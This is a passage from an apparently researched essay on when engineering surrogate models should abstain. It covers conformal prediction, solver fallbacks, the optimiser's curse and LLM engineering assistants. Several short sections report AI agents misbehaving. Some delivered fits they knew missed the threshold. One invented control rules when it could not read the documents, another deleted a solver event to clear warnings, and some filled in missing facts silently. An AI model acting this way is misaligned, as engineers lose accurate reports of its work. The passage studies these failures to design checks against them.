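The cheapest choice is for the surrogate to answer for only 40 designs and refer the other 60 to the solver. Going from 40 to 60 referrals catches only one more bad prediction, but one in 20 is 5%, which is still above the threshold. With the useless detector, every design has a 10% chance of being bad, so the firm should send all of them to the solver, pay 20,000, and not use the surrogate. In this example, the surrogate saves 8,000, but only if the detector works.

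The threshold also depends on the job. In early sketching, a mistake might cost only 400 because a later check will catch it, and the threshold rises to 50%. If the solver is badly wrong for 1% of designs, a referral costs 250 on average instead of 200, and the threshold becomes 5%. A toolmaker usually doesn't know its customers' costs, so a single threshold will suit few of them.

Alternatively, the user can set a maximum error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the aim as answering as often as possible while keeping the selective risk below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer this approach where penalties are hard to state, such as the penalty for a self-driving car handing control back to its driver.

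The cost rule needs a probability, but scores like those of Altair and Ansys only rank designs. A developer can convert these scores to probabilities by measuring how often predictions in each band of scores are bad. Rabanser and Papernot show that this kind of rescaling does little to improve the risk-coverage curve, because it rarely changes the order of the designs. The developer still needs it to find the point on the curve where the chance of a bad prediction is 4%.

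### From never wrong to rarely wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener examine the strictest requirement, that a model is never wrong when it answers. They assume the data contain no noise and the true function is one of a known set of candidates. The best strategy is then to answer only where all the candidates that fit the data agree. In the stall example, the training data fit both a straight line and a curve that drops, but the two disagree at 18 degrees, so the model would abstain there.

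This strategy answers more often as the data grow if the set of candidates is finite, but it may never answer if the set is infinite. El-Yaniv and Wiener found that even for models that separate two classes with a straight line, there are data on which a model that must never be wrong has to withhold every answer. A toolmaker who wants useful answers has to accept some errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method sets a limit on those errors for an already trained neural network. It tries different thresholds on labelled examples, calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each, and picks one whose limit is just below the target. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target of 1%, the network answered for 78.6% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee holds with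 99.9% probability, provided the new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones.

They used about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold, and few engineering firms can spare that many solver runs. For the 3 bad predictions in 80 answers, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below 9.4%, even if the developer fixed the threshold in advance. That is barely better than the 10% error rate without a detector. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 1%, the developer would need 299 answered test designs with no bad predictions.

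Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network to predict and to abstain at the same time. The developer chooses what share of cases to answer, and the network learns to be accurate on those cases. In one test, the network predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, using 1,030 samples. The typical error was 6.2 MPa when the network answered every time, 5.5 MPa when it answered 80% of the time, and 5.2 MPa when it answered half the time. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-10, where withholding a fifth of the answers cut the error rate from 6.8% to 0.9%.

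The errors on the concrete samples were probably spread over most of them, since even samples of the same mix differ in strength. Abstention helps a lot only when the errors are concentrated in cases the model can identify.

Training a network to abstain may also worsen the predictions it withholds. In the picture test, the network could barely distinguish the classes of the pictures it abstained on, presumably because training had concentrated on the others. A developer who showed such predictions with a warning, instead of withholding them, could therefore be showing worse predictions than an ordinary surrogate would have made.

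### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each answer an error interval with a known reliability. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The developer trains the surrogate and sets aside n other designs with known results, called the calibration set.
2. The developer computes the size of the surrogate's error on each of these designs.
3. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate.
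4. For each new design, the interval is the prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration designs and a failure rate of 10%, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.012, a predicted drag coefficient of 0.282 gets an interval from 0.270 to 0.294. If the new design comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, writes the guarantee as:

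P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the interval for design X and Y is the true result. The argument requires nothing of the surrogate's accuracy or of the shape of the error distribution. A poor surrogate simply gets wide intervals.

Chin tested the method on a surrogate for heat conduction, and the intervals contained 89.1% of the true values against a target of 90%. A small shortfall like this is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the average coverage over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that the coverage with a single set follows a beta distribution. For a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration designs and about 1 with 999.

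Very small calibration sets can't support strong guarantees. In the specimen declaration for the cooling surrogate, the largest error against the meters of five buildings was 14%. A sixth building from the same source has a one in six chance of having a larger error than any of the five, so the probability that its error is within 14% is only 83%.

The guarantee also holds on average across designs, so a 90% interval could contain the true drag for 98% of saloons and 60% of SUVs. For a predicted map, the average may also be taken over points. Forma's rapid wind mode returns a grid of about 40,000 points. If a similar tool put a 90% interval on the wind speed at each point, about 4,000 true values would be outside their intervals on a typical map. Researchers have begun to build intervals that hold for a whole map at once, but these have to be wider.

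An engineer can use a prediction interval to decide when to abstain. If a car's drag coefficient must be below 0.300, an interval from 0.270 to 0.294 means the tool can pass the car. If it must be below 0.290, the same interval includes both passing and failing values, so the tool should refer the car to the solver. With 90% intervals, at most 10% of all designs would get a wrong verdict. But if the tool answers for only half of them, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to give error guarantees for models that abstain.

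### Designs from another source

The guarantee depends on the ranking argument, which fails when new designs come from a different source than the calibration cases. A lift surrogate calibrated on angles up to 10 degrees might have errors below 0.02 on every calibration case. At 18 degrees it would predict a lift coefficient of 2.0 with an interval from 1.98 to 2.02, even though the wing has stalled. The error scales that Tangsali and colleagues fitted on familiar aerofoils failed at steeper angles for the same reason.

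An optimiser can invalidate the guarantee even within the training range. If it compares 1,000 cars and picks the one with the lowest predicted drag, it will favour cars whose drag the surrogate underestimates. The chosen car's true drag is therefore more likely than an average car's to fall outside its predicted interval.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) nevertheless reports guaranteed error bars for physical surrogates outside their training range. This is possible because only the calibration set has to represent the conditions of use. A developer could train a surrogate on fastbacks and calibrate it on 99 estates, and the wider intervals would be valid for estates. But the developer has to know in advance that the surrogate will be used on estates, and has to spend 19,800 simulating them, at 200 per solver run.

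*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of machines that learn by imitating experts, notes that a guarantee against every possible shift requires either assumptions about the problem or the freedom to abstain. GeoQ relies on assumptions when it learns how quickly errors grow with distance. Abstaining can preserve the guarantee without such assumptions, but the tool may then answer very few questions.

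### A prediction that only starts the solver

When a tool withholds an answer, another method has to supply one, and it can use the rejected prediction as a starting point. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a surrogate to predict the whole flow around an aerofoil, then start a solver from that prediction. The solver measures how far the flow violates the governing equations, computes a correction from a linear approximation, and repeats this until the violation is a hundred-millionth of what it would be for a uniform wind.

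Flow solvers that use Newton's method converge extremely fast near the solution but are unreliable far from it. In a simple case, each step squares the error, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001, but an error of 2 becomes 4 and then 16. Solvers normally start from a uniform flow and need many small steps to get close enough. Starting from a surrogate's prediction can skip most of those steps, even when the prediction is too inaccurate to use as the answer.

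The researchers tested this on 16,399 flows near the speed of sound around 3,405 aerofoils that an optimiser had generated. Of these shapes, 99.6% were further from their nearest training shapes than 99% of the training shapes are from one another. In the worst 5% of cases, the surrogate alone had an error of at least 0.056 in the lift coefficient. With the solver, that figure fell to 0.000036.

The speed-ups over an ordinary solver run were substantial:

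- For 200 aerofoil flows, the median solver time fell by a factor of 5.8.
- For three-dimensional wings with about 3.5 million cells, it fell from 472 to 89 seconds, and the typical speed-up was 5.2-fold.
- A search for a low-drag aerofoil took 0.82 hours instead of 14.12, a 17.3-fold speed-up.

The last figure comes from a second use of the surrogate, which ranked 32 new designs in each round so that the solver evaluated only the best four. When the solver evaluated all 32, the search was 6.7 times as fast as the ordinary one and found designs with slightly less drag. When the solver evaluates only four, a bad design can't win because the optimiser keeps only results from the solver, but the search can miss a good design if the surrogate ranks it too low.

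A harder task was designing thin aerofoils for a drone on Mars, far outside the surrogate's training range. The surrogate alone predicted a drag coefficient of −0.156 for one candidate, which would mean the air was pulling it forwards. Only four of its six searches produced an acceptable design, whereas all six succeeded with the solver.

With this arrangement, a narrow training range mostly increases the solving time. With a surrogate trained on about 1,000 samples, 1% of the full set, the solver reached its target in 2.90 seconds, compared with 1.76 seconds with the full set and 10.10 seconds without a surrogate. The tool's stated range of valid conditions would be mainly the solver's, and the result would still contain errors from the solver's turbulence model and mesh.

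If a solver run becomes 5.8 times cheaper, its cost falls from 200 to about 34, and the cost rule's threshold for a referral falls from 4% to 0.7%. Running the solver on all 100 designs in the earlier example would cost about 3,450, compared with 12,000 for the cheapest row of the table. The solver would still be too slow for some uses, because the surrogate takes about 0.1 seconds and adding the solver makes each answer nearly 20 times slower.

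The solver also failed to reach its target within the 12-second limit in 533 of the 16,399 cases (3.25%). Lei and colleagues let the surrogate make a second prediction when a run stalled, which raised the success rate in those cases from 71% to 85%. For wings, the solver missed its target in 4 of 1,085 cases, and the researchers scored the original surrogate prediction instead. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a commercial tool that did the same without telling the user would return unchecked predictions for the designs its solver had failed on.

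### Quantum calculations on demand

Materials scientists have automated the whole sequence of abstaining, recalculating and retraining. To simulate a melting crystal, a program calculates the force on every atom, uses the forces to calculate where the atoms will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) later, and repeats. Quantum calculations give good forces but are slow. If each one took ten minutes, the million steps in a nanosecond would take 19 years. A learned interatomic potential is a surrogate for these calculations that predicts the forces from the positions of neighbouring atoms.

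During a simulation of a million steps, the atoms can move into arrangements missing from the training data, and nobody can inspect every step. In 2017 Evgeny Podryabinkin and Alexander Shapeev proposed a measure of extrapolation that the program can compute at each step. The program selects a varied set of training arrangements and expresses the features of each new arrangement as a weighted sum of theirs. The measure is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, and a value up to 1 counts as interpolation. In a common setup, the program saves an arrangement for a quantum calculation when the value passes 2 and stops the simulation when it passes 10. It then runs the quantum calculations, adds the results to the training data, retrains the potential and resumes the simulation. Quantum calculations for 500 arrangements take about three and a half days.

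The thresholds are rules of thumb from experience with atoms and may not suit other problems. For example, when a straight line is drawn through lift data at 0 and 10 degrees, a prediction at 5 degrees gives the two points weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A prediction at 18 degrees gives them weights of −0.8 and 1.8, so the measure is 1.8. That is below the threshold of 2, so the stall would not trigger a recalculation.

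The method suits atoms because the quantum program accepts the same input as the potential, runs without supervision and nearly always returns an answer. Each time the potential abstains, the quantum calculation also adds data where the potential lacked it. However, a potential can handle millions of atoms, while a quantum calculation usually manages a few hundred, so researchers have to cut out the unfamiliar region, which creates artificial surfaces. A wind tool that recalculated only the steep corner of a site would have a similar problem at the edges.

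### Refusing, warning or handing over

Most engineering tools don't have such a convenient fallback. Their makers have to choose whether the tool should respond to a flagged design by refusing to answer, showing the answer with a warning, or passing the design to a solver.

Handing the case to the solver is usually best where the solver is reliable and fast enough. In the earlier example, the total cost with 20 referrals was 19,000. If the tool showed warnings instead and users ignored half of them at random, they would miss three or four more bad predictions, and the total cost would average 34,500. The example doesn't show how engineers respond to warnings in practice, but 13 of the 20 warnings are false alarms, which gives users some reason to ignore them.

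A warning makes more sense than withholding the answer when a mistake would do little harm and someone will check the result later, as in a first comparison of building layouts. The warning is more useful if it gives a reason and the likely size of the error.

Refusing to answer keeps a bad number out of a report, but it leaves the user to do the work. If an engineer must set up a solver run by hand at a cost of 1,000, the threshold for abstaining rises from 4% to 20%. A tool with a built-in solver should therefore withhold answers more readily than one without. Refusal can also lead users to change the input until the tool accepts it, much as ThitipatP got a result from Forma's solver by flattening the terrain.

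### When no fallback exists

A tool with a solver can still lack a fallback, because the solver may fail on the designs that need it, as it did on ThitipatP's site. Some surrogates have no solver behind them. A model of concrete strength may learn directly from laboratory tests, and the only authoritative check on a new mix is to cast samples and crush them after, by convention, 28 days. Nobody can check a forecast of a glacier's mass in 2100 before then. If an input is missing, such as the tower that shades an office, a solver will repeat the error until someone adds it to the inputs.

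In other cases there is no time to run a simulation. If a model that steers a surgical robot might abstain during an operation, the robot's designers need to give it a safe response that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as holding still or returning control to the surgeon.

Where no other method can take over, a tool can still report which condition is unmet and what evidence would show whether its result is valid. The engineer may then be able to change the design to meet the condition. For example, an architect could replace a twisted tower with a regular one that the standard wind procedures cover. This is legitimate because the finished building will also be regular, whereas a hill flattened only in the software will still be there when the building goes up.

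## Design generators and language-model assistants

When an engineer checks a single design with an unbiased surrogate, the error is as likely to make the design look worse as better. A generative design program compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best predicted score, so it tends to pick a design whose error makes it look better than it is. The search through 1,000 cars invalidated a conformal interval for the same reason.

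### The best of a thousand predictions

Suppose a program searches for a car with low drag. The candidates' true drag coefficients average 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The surrogate's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.003. The true coefficients and the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √(0.004² + 0.003²) = 0.005. The lowest of 1,000 such predictions averages about 0.284, which is 3.24 standard deviations below the mean.

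Real differences between the cars account for 64% of the variance in the predictions (0.004² ÷ 0.005²), so on average 64% of the winner's apparent advantage is real, which puts its true drag at about 0.290.

| Candidates | Winner's predicted drag | Winner's true drag, on average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2923 | 0.2951 | −0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.2875 | 0.2920 | −0.0045 |
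| 1,000 | 0.2838 | 0.2896 | −0.0058 |
| 10,000 | 0.2807 | 0.2877 | −0.0069 |

A longer search still finds better cars, but it also overestimates their quality by more, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. If the firm needs a drag coefficient of 0.285, the typical winner among 1,000 seems to qualify but has only about a 3% chance of doing so.

Unfamiliar designs make the problem much worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cars are outside the surrogate's operating envelope because their shapes are unlike the training data, and the surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.012. Their true drag is no better than that of the others, but the search almost always picks one of them because large errors produce the most extreme predictions. The chosen car's predicted drag is about 0.268, but its true drag is about 0.297, barely better than that of a car picked at random.

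In practice, a surrogate's errors are rarely independent, because it usually makes similar errors on similar cars. A thousand small variations on one car therefore offer fewer chances of a lucky error than this example suggests.

### Two sedans

Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization*, tested a search with safeguards against both problems. They trained a surrogate to predict drag from solver runs on three cars: a people carrier (MPV), an SUV and a sedan. They used 120 of each car's 150 variants for training. The surrogate's average error on held-back variants of the same three cars was 1.16%.

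Before a search begins, a gate compares the starting car with the training cars, using features computed by the surrogate's network. It checks the distance to the nearest training car, the average distance to the nearest five, and how close the starting car's features are in direction to those of the most similar training car. The car counts as familiar if it passes two of the three tests. The researchers set the thresholds by leaving out each training car in turn and comparing it with the rest, so they reflect typical distances between neighbours.

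A second sedan, with different proportions and details, failed all three tests. A declared envelope of "MPVs, SUVs and sedans" would have included it. The rejection was justified, because the surrogate's average error on 15 held-out variants of this car was 14.88%, and its R² was −18.42. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a car's true drag, ŷ is the predicted drag and ȳ is the average true drag of the test cars. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts ȳ scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than that constant prediction. A score of −18.42 means the surrogate's squared errors add up to 19.42 times those of the constant prediction. The surrogate also identified the car with less drag in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it would have been a poor guide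 for a search.

The researchers then simulated 150 variants of the new sedan, using 120 to adapt the surrogate, 15 to validate it and 15 to test it. The average error on the test cars fell to 1.84%, R² rose to 0.9525, and the surrogate ranked 92% of pairs correctly. Ten of the 15 predictions were still off by more than 1%.

The two R² values are hard to reconcile with the average errors. They imply that the root-mean-square error fell about twentyfold, but the average error in the drag coefficient fell only sevenfold, from 0.0406 to 0.0057. Both can be true only if a single car accounted for most of the original error. The average errors are probably more reliable, and they also show a large improvement.

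With the adapted surrogate, the search found a version of the sedan with a predicted drag of 0.2599. The solver gave 0.2541, which is 7.43% below the starting value of 0.2745. This time the surrogate overestimated the drag, so the car was better than predicted. The table compares all the searches, and its last column shows the improvement found by the solver divided by the predicted improvement.

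| Car | Starting drag | Predicted for the winner | Solver's result | Actual ÷ predicted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPV | 0.3213 | 0.2905 | 0.2875 | 1.10 |
| SUV | 0.3645 | 0.3389 | 0.3486 | 0.62 |
| SUV, after more simulations | 0.3645 | 0.3397 | 0.3355 | 1.17 |
| Sedan | 0.3096 | 0.2966 | 0.2967 | 0.99 |
| New sedan, adapted surrogate | 0.2745 | 0.2599 | 0.2541 | 1.40 |

Only the initial SUV search clearly shows a favourable error, with predicted drag 2.78% too low. A later check helped here. It sends the winning design to the solver if its features are further from the training-data average than those of 60% of the training cars. The error was above the 2.5% limit, so the researchers simulated more cars like the SUV, retrained the surrogate and searched again. The solver-confirmed improvement rose from 4.36% to 7.96%.

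This check is strict in one respect, since 40% of the training cars would fail it. But the training data form three separate clusters, and the average of the data may lie in the empty space between them. A hybrid of an SUV and a sedan could be close to that average and pass, although no training car resembles it. The gate's nearest-neighbour distances would catch such a car more reliably, but the gate is applied only to the starting design.

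The searches also had few opportunities for error because every candidate was a modest variation on its starting car. A language model had kept the changes small by turning design rules into limits on a few regions, such as the bumper corners and the edge of the spoiler. Five results are too few to show how often winners have favourable errors, and testing one unfamiliar car can't show how often the gate would miss such cars.

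### Keeping a search inside the envelope

The simplest safeguard is to give the optimiser the declared limits as constraints, including excluded combinations such as large windows with clear glass. This works for any condition written down as a number or a list.

For other conditions, a developer can add a penalty for uncertainty. When the aim is low drag, the score becomes:

score = predicted drag + k × estimated uncertainty

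In the example with 100 unfamiliar cars, suppose the surrogate correctly reports an uncertainty of 0.003 for familiar cars and 0.012 for unfamiliar ones. With k = 2, a familiar car wins about 70% of searches, and with k = 3 about 96%. But if the surrogate reports only 0.004 for the unfamiliar cars, one of them wins practically every search even with k = 3. Such errors are realistic, since in NVIDIA's tests the estimated uncertainty on estate cars grew much less than the error did.

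A trust region relies less on the surrogate's estimate of its own error. The search starts from a design the solver has already evaluated and may move only a limited distance from it. The solver then evaluates the best design found there, and the program divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. Under a common rule, the program shrinks the region if this ratio is below a quarter and enlarges it if the ratio is above three-quarters. The first SUV search had a ratio of 0.62, so the region would have stayed the same size. But a search confined to small steps can miss a better design that is very different.

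Whichever method the developer uses, the solver should evaluate the final candidates, as it did in the drone aerofoil searches. The declared error should also come from designs that earlier searches selected. An average over randomly chosen designs, like the 1.16% for the three familiar cars, is a poor guide to the error for a design that a search selects.

### Language models that choose the problem

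A language model can also act as the optimiser. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), it reads the simulation results as text and proposes up to three new sets of dimensions per round, while ordinary programs build, mesh, simulate and score each design. The scores are still valid only under the conditions that apply to the solver and the parametric model of the part.

Other assistants choose the equations, materials and boundary conditions themselves. Their valid range can't be determined from a list of training simulations, because they were trained mainly on text covering practically every branch of engineering. An assistant may have been trained on text about compressible flow and still choose an incompressible solver for a fast-moving blade. Users need to know whether the assistant detects missing or unsuitable conditions and stops when it finds one.

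The general evidence from 2025 is discouraging. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included underspecified questions, false premises and questions with no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. Underspecified requests were also twice as likely as complete ones to get worse results when the model or prompt changed, so toolmakers should repeat such tests with every update.

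*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers an explanation. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, and developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and co-authors suggest a scoring method, a form of Chow's rule, that states in the question a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the same guess loses 2.2 points on average, so abstaining is better.

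A model may also detect a flaw in a question and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures detection and abstention separately. Toolmakers could borrow a method from *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents the same task with complete and incomplete instructions and counts how often they explicitly ask for clarification. For a wind assistant, the incomplete version might leave out the wind speed.

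### Models that fit the data and break the physics

More recent tests on engineering tasks show that current models are very capable but often submit work they should have rejected based on their own numbers. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, gave agents a description of a device and measurements of its behaviour, and asked them for a simulation model built from standard components. The devices included a motor, a battery-driven drive train and a real switching magnet. Two of the 16 agents, based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the task for all four simulated devices in every run.

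Nine of the agents matched the data to within the noise at least once. Of their 138 runs on the simulated devices, 58 failed, and in 39 of those the model's error was above the acceptance threshold even on the data the agent had used to fit it. The task stated the noise level, so the agent could have detected the excess error with one division. In 23 of the 39 runs, the agent reported the excess error or a limitation of the model but delivered the model anyway.

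The original task did not state the threshold. When Frochte and Schmidt added it in three cases where agents had often failed, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the old wording. The agents that still missed the threshold no longer described their fits as close to the noise. Stating a tolerance can therefore improve both an assistant's work and its report of that work.

One model of the drive train had an error that a stated tolerance would not have caught. The model reproduced all the measurements supplied with the task to within 1.03 times the noise, and it passed five further tests that the agent had never seen. But over twenty seconds its motor turned 31.4 kJ of electrical energy into 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. In this kind of motor, one constant links speed to voltage and current to torque, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers, 0.614 and 1.158.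 A simple comparison of power in and power out revealed the mistake. More measurements of current and speed could not have revealed it, because the battery voltage and other electrical values compensated for it.

Agents can also make mistakes when they check their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 finite element analysis tasks. The best model wrote correct code 87.1% of the time without running it. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. An engineer who runs the assistant once cannot tell whether that attempt succeeded.

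The researchers also examined 249 runs in which an agent finished its work but submitted incorrect code. In 73.1% of them the agent's tests covered too little, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. A trial setup with separate agents for coding and testing performed best, raising the chance of three successes in a row to 88.8%. The tasks specified the loads, materials and boundary conditions, so they didn't test whether an agent would notice a missing one.

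JuliaHub's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Fable 5 for Physical AI, which performs best?* describes similar errors. JuliaHub sells Dyad, a modelling program with a built-in assistant, and tested four language models in it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol misread a required starting velocity and gave a particle 27% too much momentum along one axis. The model's own check missed the error because it compared the velocity with the misread requirement. In the hardest task, a simulation of a NASA flight vehicle, GPT-5.6 Terra failed to extract the documents that specified the controls, then invented the control rules from other data. An engineer would want the assistant to stop when it could not extract the documents. None of the four models solved this task.

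### Putting the declaration on the solver

If a language model can't reliably recognise its limits, a toolmaker can attach the declaration to the programs the model calls. The fast-moving blade, for example, travels at 200 metres per second, or 59% of the speed of sound. An incompressible solver treats the air's density as constant, but at that speed, air that comes to rest against the blade is about 18% denser than the air around it. The solver would still run normally and return a plausible answer. If its maker declares a limit of 0.3 times the speed of sound, a few lines of code can check the blade's speed against that limit and block the run, whether a person or a language model chose the solver.

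Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built a system along these lines for simulating carbon dioxide storage underground. The language model interprets the request, writes parts of the input that fixed rules don't cover, and proposes repairs. Ordinary code does much of the rest, in several checks:

1. It checks that the input file has a structure the solver accepts.
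2. It checks that the values are physically possible and consistent with one another, for example that densities are positive.
3. It compares the input with the request, for example the rate and duration of injection.
4. After the solver has run, it checks the physics, for example that the increase in stored gas matches the amount injected.
5. It compares the saved results with the request and with any reference solution.

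Giving the language model current documentation and examples raised the number of structurally valid inputs from 5 in 20 to 20 in 20. But all 20 simulations passed every check only when ordinary code also prepared the complete input. Repairs also need limits, because during development the language model rewrote an entire input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver, so the simulation ended without taking a time step. In the later version that works from an existing file, the model may make only small local edits, which the code checks before the solver runs again.

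The result is only as good as the rules used to check it, as with the building-code assistants that sent their designs to a rule checker. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails to represent an obstacle properly in the mesh, which may produce no error message. A check on conservation of mass would not reveal the mistake, just as it would not for the wind map that ignored the buildings.

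Libraries can prevent some errors without a separate check. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports more faithful material properties when the assistant has access to a structured database of engineering knowledge. Of the 68 motor models that Frochte and Schmidt could simulate, 64 used the library's own component, which contains a single constant and therefore conserves energy.

JuliaHub's *Why the Agent Harness Matters For Physical AI* (2026) reports a large benefit from this kind of support. In the company's test, the same language model scored 0.90 in Dyad and 0.53 in Claude Code, a general coding agent, at nearly the same cost. JuliaHub was testing its own product, and it chose the tasks and the weights behind the score. The result is plausible, given what rule-based preparation did for Taverniers and colleagues, but the size of the advantage may not carry over to other work.

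In its announcement, JuliaHub also refers to an independent, peer-reviewed study of crystallisation but doesn't name it. The study may be *Assessment of the Dyad Agentic Modeling Language in Process Systems Engineering*, a preprint that compares Dyad with ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3. In its crystallisation tests, Dyad reduced the average error from over 100% to below 50% and found physically consistent steady states where other models drifted. An error approaching 50% would still be too large for many designs. The preprint compares Dyad's specialised tools with general-purpose assistants, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from the checks rather than Dyad's other tools.

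Careful checks can miss an assumption that the assistant made without the user's input. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes an assistant for designing chemical plants that assumes perfectly sharp separation in distillation columns without being told to. This can be reasonable for a first estimate, but the user needs to know. Suppose an engineer asks for the wind load on a roof without giving a wind speed, and the assistant uses 20 metres per second when the site requires 28. Wind load grows with the square of the speed, so the calculated load is about half the correct value. Every check on the solver would still pass, because 20 metres per second is a valid wind speed.

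The system built by Taverniers and colleagues deals with part of this problem. When its code detects an open choice, it either applies a predefined default and records the value and the reason, or stops to ask. However, the record leaves out values written by the language model, which are the ones an engineer most needs to see. A toolmaker could require every input to be labelled as coming from the user, a fixed rule or the language model. For the roof, the entry would read "wind speed: 20 m/s, chosen by the language model", and the tool could wait to start the solver until the engineer had confirmed or corrected the value.

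## Whether tool makers should have to declare the range

Toolmakers can already label inputs, publish error tables and block runs outside a limit, and some do. The case for requiring them to declare a tool's valid range holds only if four premises are true of that tool: users can't tell from a result that the tool has extrapolated, the maker has the records needed to tell, a declaration changes what users do, and the burden is proportionate to the harm avoided.

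### What users can see and what makers know

The first premise holds for the most important errors, which are plausible ones like the column stress that was a quarter too high. But sometimes the user knows more than the maker. The architect of the shaded office can see the tower across the street, and the maker can only help by stating that the tool doesn't account for neighbouring buildings.

The second premise is true of ready-made surrogates such as NVIDIA's car model. But Altair and Ansys sell software that customers use to train their own surrogates, so the customer holds the records. Any duty to declare the range should therefore fall on whoever trains a model and supplies it to others. Companies that sell training software could be required to make it record the range of every input automatically. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk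 one takes over the provider's legal duties.

Makers of language-model assistants are the least able to declare a range, because nobody has a list of the engineering problems the assistants' training covered. These makers can still report test results and declare the limits of the solvers their assistants call.

If a maker has no measurements to report, the correct entry is "Never compared with measurements", which is useful to the buyer and takes almost no effort to write.

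### Whether people act on a stated limit

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it comes from outside engineering design. In 2023 Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong came close to testing a declaration. They gave some of their 225 participants short descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI model did well or badly, then asked them to judge reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds with the model's help. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people catch more of the model's failures and rely on it more where it was better than they were. However, the participants were not professionals working to a deadline.

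A closer comparison is a 2006 flight simulator study in which John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave pilots an aid that diagnosed whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail. The two call for opposite responses. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence in each diagnosis. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Most surrogates come with an overall accuracy figure, the kind of information that was less useful to the pilots.

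Confidence scores don't always improve decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that people who predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help followed it more when its confidence was high, but that showing them the scores didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people had too little information the model lacked to correct its mistakes. An engineer with a solver is better able to correct mistakes because the solver supplies new information, but an architect without one might see a low score and have nothing better to rely on.

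Experience only partly protects people from being misled when software gives a wrong answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

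In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested whether to show people an AI system's doubtful predictions, using wildlife photographs that the system had passed to them because it was unsure. People were most accurate when they knew that the system had deferred to them but could not see its prediction. This is a reason to withhold a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a caution.

Frequent warnings lose their effect. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those overrides were medically sound, so the figures are not error rates. They do allow a rough estimate for the earlier example, in which 20 warnings among 100 designs catch 7 of the 10 bad ones. If engineers ignored warnings at random at those rates, the total cost would be between about 34,000 and 49,000. It would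 be 19,000 if the tool automatically sent the flagged designs to a solver, and 50,000 if it gave no warnings.

The third premise is therefore true of only some declarations. Specific information can change what people do if they see it when they are making a decision. A caution that appears on every fifth design may change very little, and a limit stated in a PDF probably changes even less. Experiments with practising engineers and surrogates would settle this better than analogies with pilots and radiologists, and a toolmaker with thousands of users could easily run one.

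### What a declaration costs

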